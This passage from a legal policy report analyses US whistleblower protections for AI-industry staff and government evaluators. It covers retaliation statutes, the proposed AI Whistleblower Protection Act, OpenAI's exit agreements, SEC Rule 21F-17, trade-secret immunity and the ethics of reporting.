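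The wording still favours protection without a link between the danger and the contract, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on this. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If no link is needed, employees of companies with contracts like these are already protected if they report a dangerous model to Congress, even if the government never uses that model. Sayidali and colleagues write that federal protections for private-sector workers generally do not cover AI safety warnings, but on this broad reading there is a major exception. If courts do require a link, the law protects only staff who report dangers in what the government buys, and two engineers at the same company could have different rights because they work on different models.

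Section 4712 also limits who may receive a protected report. The list includes members of Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency), officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement agencies, courts, and company staff responsible for handling misconduct. It does not include journalists or CAISSI (formerly CAISI), so an engineer who warns only CAISSI's evaluators risks having no protection under the section unless one of them helps oversee the contract.

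The engineer in the five-insider case is in a fairly strong position because her employer sold the model to a federal agency, which lets her link the failed test to a contract. She could give the agency's inspector general the test records and the company's public statement. These could be evidence of a violation related to the contract, especially if the company gave the agency the same false assurance. Her colleague, the contractor, would have a good argument if he worked for a subcontractor, but a weaker one if he were self-employed.

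The statute has another gap. It forbids retaliation at an official's request unless the request is a directive that the official has authority to give and the contractor has no discretion to refuse. The Congressional Record's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the House took up a bill that year to protect whistleblowers when a federal employee orders the reprisal. An earlier text, the House Oversight Democrats' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025), would amend the defence statute. The gap matters for AI because an agency whose reputation depends on a model may want to silence an engineer as much as the developer does.

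### Proving retaliation

Sarbanes-Oxley and section 4712 use the contributing-factor test and put the same burden on the employer as the Whistleblower Protection Act does. Dodd-Frank's text contains no such test, so an employer can argue that the employee must prove she would have kept her job if she had not blown the whistle.

Suppose a developer dismisses the 20 lowest-ranked of its 200 engineers. One of them ranked 150th before she reported a falsified test and 190th afterwards. If the report helped lower her rank, it contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to show that she would have ranked in the bottom 20 without the report, perhaps because she had missed a series of deadlines. Showing that it had a real need to cut jobs would not be enough.

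The Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) that an employee does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. Trevor Murray researched commercial mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports, and the bank later dismissed him. A jury found for him, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not required proof of retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. A manager who dismisses an engineer because her warnings make colleagues uncomfortable can therefore violate Sarbanes-Oxley even if the manager feels no ill will toward her.

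After Murray's victory, the appeals court threw out the verdict again in February 2025. This time it held that the report had to have actually contributed to the dismissal, whereas the judge had let jurors count anything that "tended to affect" the decision. The difference matters when a company has several reasons for a dismissal and the only evidence linking it to the report is timing.

A dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026 shows the difficulty. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her concerns and that the reason was her sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation. It is unclear from these accounts who is right.

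Sayidali and colleagues say that almost no one can prove that their dismissal was retaliation. Under the contributing-factor test, the dismissed employee would not have to prove that OpenAI invented the accusation, only that her objections played a part. The short interval between her objections and her dismissal would help her. OpenAI could answer with evidence of when the male employee complained, who investigated, and how the company had treated other people accused of similar conduct. A complaint made before her objections would be much better evidence for OpenAI than one a manager sought out afterwards. But she would reach this stage only if a statute protected her objections. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time, and Dodd-Frank would require a report to the SEC, so a federal claim might depend on section 4712 or its defence counterpart.

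### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

The U.S. Senate text of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects reports on two subjects, one of which is an "AI security vulnerability". This is a security failure or lapse that could let someone acquire emerging AI technology, by theft or other means. Emerging technology means a system at least comparable to the state of the art at the time. An engineer could report that a leading model's weights are badly guarded before anyone steals them, without having to predict that the theft would hurt anyone. The definition does not cover a model that breaks out of its test environment unaided, because nobody has acquired it.

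An "AI violation" is either a violation of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Breaking a state law such as California's SB 53 counts only if it also involves such a danger.

The bill protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, although commentators, including Sayidali and colleagues, usually describe it as protecting reports of dangers. Suppose an engineer discovers on Monday that a model can help attackers shut down a power grid, tells her manager that day, and is fired on Tuesday. The company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond when she spoke, so she had reported no violation. A court might well reject such an unattractive argument, especially since the bill protects any information "regarding" a violation. But Congress could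 remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, so it would protect the contractor in the five-insider case, who is probably not protected under California law. "Employer" means anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work, so the bill also extends to companies that only use AI. It would help outside evaluators less. A testing firm could not dismiss its own employee for a protected report, but the developer could probably end the firm's contract without violating the bill, because it pays the firm and not the employee.

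A worker could report to the Attorney General, the appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company who the worker reasonably believes can deal with the problem. The bill does not require the agency to be federal, so California's Attorney General would probably qualify. CAISI might not, because it does not regulate developers. The bill does not protect disclosures to the press.

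A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. The contributing-factor test would apply at the department because the bill adopts the burdens of proof from an aviation whistleblower law.

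Under the bill, an employee must file a complaint before suing. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, but it adopts the procedures of the aviation law, which allows 90 days. The six-year period for claims that Legal 500 reports applies only to the lawsuit, so an engineer who relied on it and waited four months to file a complaint could lose her claim.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | Section 4712 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
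|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step after retaliation | Labor Department complaint within 180 days | Lawsuit, usually within six years | Inspector general complaint within three years | Labor Department complaint, apparently within 90 days |
| When a court can hear the claim | After 180 days without a final decision | At once | After the agency refuses relief, or 210 days without an order | After 180 days without a final decision |
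| Back pay | Single | Double | Single | Double |
| Can an employer enforce an earlier agreement to arbitrate? | No | Yes, according to some appeals courts | Yes, according to one appeals court | No |

A worker who wins a case would also get the job back with the same seniority and receive compensation that includes legal costs. The ban on forced arbitration matters because arbitration is usually private, so other staff and the public may never learn what the employee reported. The bill offers no reward for information and, unlike SB 53, does not require companies to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

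### The rival texts and state law

In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley, the bill's Republican sponsor, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. They also say the amendment strengthens the proposal by adding contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covers them.

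The Great American AI Act is a much wider proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft includes whistleblower protections for AI employees and defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for casualties and property damage. Sayidali and colleagues prefer Grassley's bill and call it the most robust proposal so far.

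The House sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The one on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Saxena's list of these duties includes nothing on whistleblowers. The new reporting duties could still help staff if Congress also passed Grassley's bill, which protects reports of federal violations. An employee could then report a hidden incident without having to prove a danger. The FRONTIER Act alone would not necessarily protect employees who report violations.

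The House draft would also pre-empt, or override, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while preserving generally applicable laws, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

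SB 53's protection for danger reports would be vulnerable to pre-emption because it applies only to frontier developers. California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and Illinois's general whistleblower law cover every industry, so they would probably survive. Section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations, so if federal duties replaced SB 53's transparency rules, a California engineer could still report a breach of those duties. But she could lose her right under SB 53 to report a catastrophic risk when no one has broken a law. Engineers in New York and Illinois would keep a similar right under their states' general laws. Grassley's bill contains no pre-emption clause and would leave all these state protections in place.

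*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to pre-empt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan's version would be less likely to pre-empt SB 53, but courts might have to decide whether a state law with stronger whistleblower protection and weaker audit rules is more or less stringent overall.

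### The arguments

Supporters of Sen. Chuck Grassley's bill say that insiders have repeatedly warned of dangers before regulators did, often about conduct that was not yet illegal. That argument comes from a letter by 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology, and was published by Grassley's office. Grassley stresses restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements, which he believes deter staff from approaching the government. Sayidali and colleagues argue that Congress should not wait for an AI catastrophe, noting that it passed Sarbanes-Oxley only after the Enron scandal and Dodd-Frank only after the 2008 financial crisis.

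The best objection to the bill is that it is too broad. It protects reports of any federal violation "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. Taken literally, this could include a wage violation at a hospital while its doctors use AI to read scans. The worker who reports it might deserve protection, but the violation has little to do with the risks of AI. Employers can also object that double back pay encourages weak claims from people who expect to lose their jobs for other reasons. The reasonable-belief requirement excludes baseless reports, but employers would still have to pay to answer them. Congress could meet the first objection by deleting "or committed during", which would take very little protection away from AI safety staff.

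Pre-emption has attracted much more vocal opposition. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposes restricting states that want to keep workers safe. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that states have acted as a backstop while Congress stalled. Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the House draft, argues that fifty different state laws would make the United States fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. On whistleblowing, the opponents' case is stronger until Congress passes a protection at least as broad as the state protections it would displace. Houchin's concern about conflicting rules also applies less to retaliation, since a company can comply with every state's whistleblower law by not punishing staff who report.

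### Where the texts stand

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 reports the attempt without naming an objector and describes the bill as still pending on 5 November. Senator Rand Paul objected in September to a different AI bill, John Kennedy's proposal to require a "kill switch" in advanced models (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Another Republican objection stopped a separate AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Neither report shows that anyone opposed whistleblower protection itself.

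Grassley's bill is with the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and there is no report of a vote on it since the September attempt. Neither the bill nor its House companion, which Obernolte sponsors according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, has become law. The defence bill offered another route, but Grassley and Coons's amendment would become law only if the version that both chambers passed included it. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues wrote that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill's contents.

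The Great American AI Act has been split up. The House Science Committee approved the parts sent to it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a vote in December, but that timetable looked doubtful once Trahan began rewriting the text without his agreement.

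Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Grassley's party will no longer control the Senate's agenda. His bill has three Democratic and three Republican sponsors, which gives it a better chance than most of returning in the new Congress.

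## Confidentiality agreements and secrecy laws in the United States

An engineer with a good claim against retaliation may still hesitate to report, because her employer could sue her for revealing what she knows. She has probably signed contracts that forbid her to discuss her work, and trade-secret law applies to her even if she signed nothing. Government evaluators also face criminal penalties.

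### Five kinds of secrecy

A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that forbids someone from revealing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and already public. An engineer who has signed only a non-disclosure agreement can publish an essay calling her former employer reckless, as long as it reveals nothing confidential.

A trade secret, such as a model's weights, is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Officials who learn such secrets at work have a separate duty to protect company data, mainly under the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905. Classified information is information the government has formally designated as secret because its release could damage national security.

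| | Whom it binds | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | People who sign it | SEC Rule 21F-17, whistleblower laws that forbid waivers, and courts' refusal to enforce contracts that violate public policy |
| Non-disparagement agreement | People who sign it | The same rules, and labour law for many staff who are not supervisors |
| Trade secret | Anyone who improperly acquires, uses or reveals it | The immunity in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) |
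| Government's duty to protect company data | Federal officers and employees | Legal authority to disclose, and whistleblower law for reports to certain officials |
| Classified information | People with authorised access, and sometimes others who obtain it | Special channels to inspectors general and Congress, but none to the press |

In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer can break labour law merely by offering severance pay in exchange for broad promises of silence. The ruling does not protect supervisors, and a later Board could overturn it.

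A developer's own research is not usually classified, since the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the government has long read the Atomic Energy Act as restricting weapon-design information no matter who produces it. A red-teamer who gets a model to output accurate design details might therefore hold restricted information, even if no official has seen it.

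### The OpenAI exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), which revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement with non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. According to the article, the agreement banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, meaning the stake in the company they had already earned.

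Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put his equity at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it was about 85% of his family's net worth. He believed that he had given up the equity by refusing. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but an agreement he had signed when he joined still required him to keep the company's confidential information secret.

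The day after the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known its exit documents contained a threat to do so. Vox then obtained documents that made his account harder to believe. A separation letter signed by the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. In April 2023, Altman himself had signed incorporation papers with similar terms for the company that handled the equity, though his signature does not prove that he had read those terms. Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the story broke.

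The documents also showed how OpenAI had pressured departing employees. In two cases it gave them seven days to sign, and it resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. When one former employee hired a lawyer anyway, OpenAI stopped saying that he could lose his equity and warned that he would be unable to take part in future share sales. Employees of a privately held company often can sell their shares only in sales that the company organises, so excluding him could have made his equity almost impossible to turn into cash.

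On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing a majority of past employees from existing clauses. The exception was mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. According to CNBC, the company also said it would not enforce non-solicitation terms, which typically stop leavers from recruiting former colleagues.

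The reversal restored a right to criticise but did not allow anyone to reveal confidential information. On share sales, a spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

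- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested economic benefits;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, including criticism in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets and other intellectual property;
- not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

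The last request is the most radical because it would excuse some breaches of confidentiality agreements. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists, but they did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate. A company and an employee whose report had gone unanswered for three months might disagree about whether the company's hotline was adequate.

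The request is more reasonable if it can cover confidential information without covering trade secrets. Saunders, who signed the letter, makes this distinction in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, using "trade secrets" for information about how a system works that could help a rival replicate it. Confidential information also includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. For example, an email ordering staff to hide a failed test would be confidential but would not help a competitor build anything. Some evidence is harder to separate this way, since prompts that defeat a model's safeguards may show both that the model is dangerous and how to misuse it.

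California has since adopted part of what the signatories wanted. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from using contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and it requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it does not create the right to go public that the letter's final principle describes.

### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous whistleblowers also filed a complaint about OpenAI's agreements with the SEC. Their lawyers followed it with a letter to the agency's chair on 1 July 2024. The letter became public after Senator Grassley's office obtained it from whistleblowers, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The lawyers' own press release, KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal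 Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC;
- employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law;
- employees had to give up the awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

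The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect all such contracts, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and order the company to tell past and current staff about their rights and correct its culture of secrecy. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy respected employees' rights and that it had already changed its processes.

In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees since 2023 had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. A low number would prove little, because someone who wants to report their employer secretly is unlikely to ask the employer first.

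The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. That does not show whether the agreements broke the law, since the agency can investigate privately and close a case without explanation.

### What Rule 21F-17 overrides

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, the SEC's ban on impeding reports to the agency. Even a threat to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding under the rule's official text (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The rule makes an exception for some information about the legal representation of a client, so a company's lawyers have less freedom to report than its engineers do. It also lets SEC staff speak to an employee who has contacted them without the consent of the company's lawyers.

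The rule also applies to privately held companies. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced that Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, would pay $225,000 because its separation agreements had required employees to waive whistleblower awards. OpenAI therefore could not have answered the complaint merely by saying that its shares were not publicly traded.

A company can break the rule without enforcing an agreement. In May 2026 the SEC settled a case against the shoe retailer Foot Locker, whose agreements with about 148 departing employees expressly allowed them to take part in SEC investigations but made them give up any award. Ervine (2026) notes in *SEC Enforcement* that there was no sign that Foot Locker had tried to enforce this clause or that the clause had stopped anyone from reporting. If the allegations about OpenAI are correct, its agreements went further,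 because they also required consent before an employee spoke to the authorities.

Foot Locker paid $148,000, or about $1,000 for each agreement. A penalty that size would matter very little to a leading AI developer. But the SEC has sometimes imposed much larger ones. Legal Dive reports that the investment firm D. E. Shaw was fined $10 million for agreements that barred disclosure to third parties without an exception for the SEC. Troutman (2026), a law firm, notes that companies have settled all of these cases, so no court has ruled on whether such clauses impede whistleblowers.

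The rule's main limit is that it covers only communications with the SEC about securities violations. It does not cover an engineer who tells the Department of Homeland Security that a model could disable a power grid, or who discloses anything to a newspaper.

Federal procurement rules also bar agencies from contracting with a company whose confidentiality agreements stop employees or subcontractors from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to the federal investigators authorised to receive such reports. In the five-insider case, this should prevent the developer from using an ordinary non-disclosure agreement to stop its engineer from telling an inspector general that the company deceived the agency that bought its model. The rules do not mention dangers that involve no waste, fraud or abuse.

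Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would leave most secrecy agreements in force. His office quotes him as saying that the bill is not about upending non-disclosure agreements or ending companies' rights to confidentiality. A developer could still sue an engineer who gave its training methods to a rival.

### Reporting a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). The immunity covers disclosures made in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers trade secrets included in court filings made under seal. Someone who sues over retaliation can give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

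The immunity covers more people than most whistleblower laws do. It applies to any individual, so the contractor in the five-insider case has it even though he probably has no retaliation claim in California. His testing company may not have it, because a company is not an individual. The immunity also covers reports to a broad range of officials. An engineer who confidentially reports a violation to CAISSI is speaking to a federal official, so she should be safe from a trade-secret claim even if the procurement statute does not protect her job when she reports there.

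Disclosures to UK AISI or the EU AI Office, however, do not qualify for immunity under section 1833(b), because the staff of these bodies are not American officials. An engineer in San Francisco who sends a developer's secret test method to UK AISI is not immune, even if she would have been immune had she sent the same file to a US official. Disclosures to the press do not qualify either.

For AI, the most important limit on immunity under section 1833(b) is that it requires a "suspected violation of law". New York law can protect an engineer from dismissal for telling an agency about a lawful but dangerous model. If her warning reveals a trade secret, her employer could still argue that she has no immunity because she suspected no violation. A court might be reluctant to punish a report that another statute expressly protects, but Congress could remove the risk by extending section 1833(b)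 to reports of substantial and specific dangers. Until then, she should describe the danger without revealing the secret if she can, since officials usually need to know that a model helps users build a pathogen before they need to know how the company trained it.

The immunity also protects only against liability under trade-secret law. A developer could still sue the whistleblower for breach of contract over the same disclosure, and she would have to rely on another law that overrides the agreement or argue that enforcing it would violate public policy.

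When a contract with an employee or contractor governs confidential information, the employer must mention the immunity in it or refer to a policy document that explains the immunity. An employer that does neither cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that person in a federal trade-secret case, but it can still sue for ordinary damages.

### Taking documents

Records make a report much more convincing, but section 1833(b) does not authorise anyone to break into files they have no right to see. Courts also distinguish between disclosing information and taking documents. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance employee took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity under section 1833(b), but the court refused to dismiss the case against him at the outset because it could not yet tell what the documents contained or whether he had used them only to report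 a violation.

No single test applies to every whistleblower. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a discrimination case, a federal appeals court weighed six factors:

- how the employee obtained the documents;
- whom she gave them to;
- what they contained, including how sensitive they were and how relevant to her claim;
- why she handed them over;
- what the employer's privacy policy covered;
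- whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

The employee lost. She had given her lawyers confidential customer files that did not show the discrimination she alleged.

The amount of material an employee takes also matters. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied almost 11 gigabytes of data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a judgment against her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The court did not decide whether to recognize an exception for whistleblowers, but said that they would have to show why they reasonably needed the documents to pursue their claim.

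A trial court in the same circuit was more sympathetic in *Erhart v. BofI* (2017). Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a bank, had kept documents about suspected wrongdoing, and the bank sued him. The judge let him argue that public policy excused his conduct, because that depended on whether each step had been reasonable.

These decisions suggest how the engineer in the five-insider case should act. She already has access to the test records through her work. A copy of the summary showing 30 failures in 100 runs, together with the public statement, would be enough to show the contradiction. Downloading the whole test archive would be much harder to justify, and copying the model's weights would be indefensible because the weights would not help prove that the company misdescribed the test. She would be safer giving the summary to a lawyer or an agency than storing it in a personal cloud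 account. If she fears that the company will delete the other records, she can tell the agency where they are, and it may be able to demand them.

### The evaluator who holds a developer's secrets

The CAISSI evaluator may know the same facts, but as a federal employee she is subject to the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905). The Act makes it a crime to disclose, without legal authority, information learned in official work that relates to a company's trade secrets, processes or operations, among other things. An employee who commits the offence can be imprisoned for up to one year and must lose her job. The Act covers much more than trade secrets. Courts have read it to cover at least the confidential business information that is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. It would probably cover a developer's unpublished test records if the developer gave them to CAISSI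 on a promise of confidentiality.

The agreement between CAISI and the developer may add restrictions. The agreement binds the agency and the developer, but the agency can instruct its staff to follow it or ask them to sign a confidentiality form. Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13), officials may not implement or enforce such a form unless it contains a prescribed statement, which lawyers often call the anti-gag statement, that the form does not override employees' rights to communicate with Congress, report to an inspector general or use any other whistleblower protection. The provision also prohibits agreements that restrict employees from disclosing wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel.

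The statement preserves existing rights and duties but adds no new rights. Those duties include the ones in section 1905, so the statement does not give an evaluator permission to call a reporter. It is less clear what happens if a developer asks her to sign its own form before giving her access to a model. CAISSI would be unwise to let her sign a form that lacks the statement, because CAISSI's managers could then be implementing a prohibited agreement.

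### What MacLean decided

The Whistleblower Protection Act generally does not protect a federal employee who publicly discloses information if the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law", or if an executive order specifically requires the information to be kept secret for reasons of national defence or foreign affairs.

The Supreme Court considered the first part of that exception in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). In July 2003, soon after a briefing about a possible hijacking plot, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas. A supervisor told Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, that this was to save money on hotels. MacLean thought the decision was dangerous and illegal, and told a reporter about it. The story alarmed members of Congress, and the TSA reversed the decision within a day. When the TSA later learned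 that MacLean was the source, it dismissed him for revealing sensitive security information.

The government argued that TSA regulations prohibited the disclosure. The Court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two. It reasoned that Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same provision, so "law" alone did not include regulations. The government also argued that the statute behind the regulations prohibited the disclosure. The majority disagreed because the statute only told the agency to write rules about information whose disclosure the agency judged harmful to transport security. The two dissenters thought Congress had required the prohibition and left the agency to fill in the details.

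On this reasoning, neither a testing agreement nor a CAISI policy that calls all test results confidential can by itself remove the evaluator's protection, because neither is a statute.

Section 1905 is a more serious obstacle because it is a statute that applies directly to federal employees and punishes disclosure even if no agency has written rules. The evaluator's best reply is that it is not *specific* enough to remove a whistleblower's protection. She could cite, by analogy, *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), in which a federal appeals court held that section 1905 was too broad to count as a statute that specifically exempts information from release under the Freedom of Information Act. The section covers almost any business information and prohibits only disclosures "not authorized by law", and agencies can sometimes authorize disclosures through regulations.

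She could also argue that the Whistleblower Protection Act itself authorises her disclosure, but this argument is circular. The Act protects her only if no law specifically prohibits the disclosure, and section 1905 prohibits it only if no law authorises it. A court would probably reject her argument, because the Act stops agencies from punishing employees and does not expressly authorise the release of company secrets. Section 1905 probably does specifically prohibit the disclosure of core secrets such as weights and training methods. Her argument is stronger for a bare test result, but relying on it would still be a considerable risk.

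Another statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, could make the evaluator's position worse. Federal laboratories often work with companies through cooperative research and development agreements, as NIST did for the AI safety consortium it launched in 2024. The statute prohibits anyone from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that a laboratory obtains from its partner under such an agreement. It has no exception for disclosures "authorized by law", so it looks more like a specific prohibition than section 1905 does. The legal form of CAISI's agreement with a developer could therefore determine whether its evaluator has any protection for disclosing information publicly.

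### The press, an inspector general and Congress

Suppose the evaluator believes that the developer deceived the agency that bought its model, and that her evidence falls within the Whistleblower Protection Act. If she gives the test records to a journalist, the Act protects her only if a court accepts her narrow reading of section 1905 and no other statute specifically prohibits the disclosure. Even then, the Act protects her employment but would not necessarily stop a prosecution. She would be safer telling the journalist something that contains no company information, such as that her managers had ordered staff to delay a report for political reasons.

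She is much safer giving the same records to the Commerce Department's inspector general. The Act's protection for reports to inspectors general and the Office of Special Counsel has no "specifically prohibited by law" exception, so the dispute over section 1905 does not affect her protection from retaliation. A prosecution would also be hard to justify, because federal law authorises inspectors general to receive employees' complaints about violations and dangers.

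Disclosing unclassified information to Congress is nearly as safe. Since an amendment in December 2019, the Act has expressly protected such disclosures without that exception, and an older law, 5 U.S.C. 7211, protects federal employees' right to give information to a committee or member. However, the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause would allow a senator to read the developer's secrets aloud in a hearing, and neither the developer nor CAISI could sue the senator. The evaluator can reduce that risk by giving the records to committee staff, marking which parts are commercially sensitive, and leaving out anything not needed to show that the public statement was false.

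## When reporting is a duty

Whistleblower law protects certain reports but usually doesn't require them. Whether someone who knows of wrongdoing ought to report it is a moral question, and philosophers have given two main answers. Richard De George bases the duty on the harm a report could prevent, while Michael Davis bases it on the whistleblower's own part in the wrongdoing.

### Preventing harm or ending complicity

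De George developed his view in *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981), an article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. He argued that engineers may go public about a product if:

1. it will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
2. they have told their superiors about their concern;
3. they have got no satisfaction and have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

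Going public is then permissible, but it becomes a duty only if two further conditions hold:

4. the engineer has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer;
5. there is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

De George concluded that Ford's engineers had no duty to go public. In his textbook *Business Ethics*, he relaxed the last condition, requiring good reason to believe that disclosure will work and a chance of success worth the personal risk.

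Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), objected that this account fits few real whistleblowers. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, testified about their faulty seals after the shuttle Challenger had exploded, too late to prevent the deaths. Davis argued that people like Boisjoly have a duty to speak because silence would make them complicit. On his view, someone must reveal what she learned through her work if she belongs voluntarily to a legitimate organisation and believes that it is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. She can tell the public or a suitable representative of the public.

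De George's criteria do not yet permit the engineer in the five-insider case to go public, because she has told nobody at the company. Even if she tells her manager, the head of safety and the board, and none of them acts, she still has to show serious and considerable harm, which a failure rate in a test does not establish. An impartial observer could accept that the company's public statement is false and still doubt that there is a danger.

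She can show the confidential records to an inspector general fairly safely, but the company could sue her for giving them to a newspaper. Without them, she has only her word. On De George's view, she probably has no duty to go public, and whether she may do so depends on how much harm she can reasonably expect.

She can meet Davis's conditions more easily because the wrong is the false statement itself, so she does not have to predict an attack. If she designed the test or worked on the safeguards, the company is using her work to make its claim credible. Confidentiality is also less of an obstacle, since an inspector general is a suitable representative of the public. But her belief that the company lied has to be true, so she should first find out whether the company had set a pass mark that the model met. She should also ask for a correction, because an honest one would end the deception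 without an outside report.

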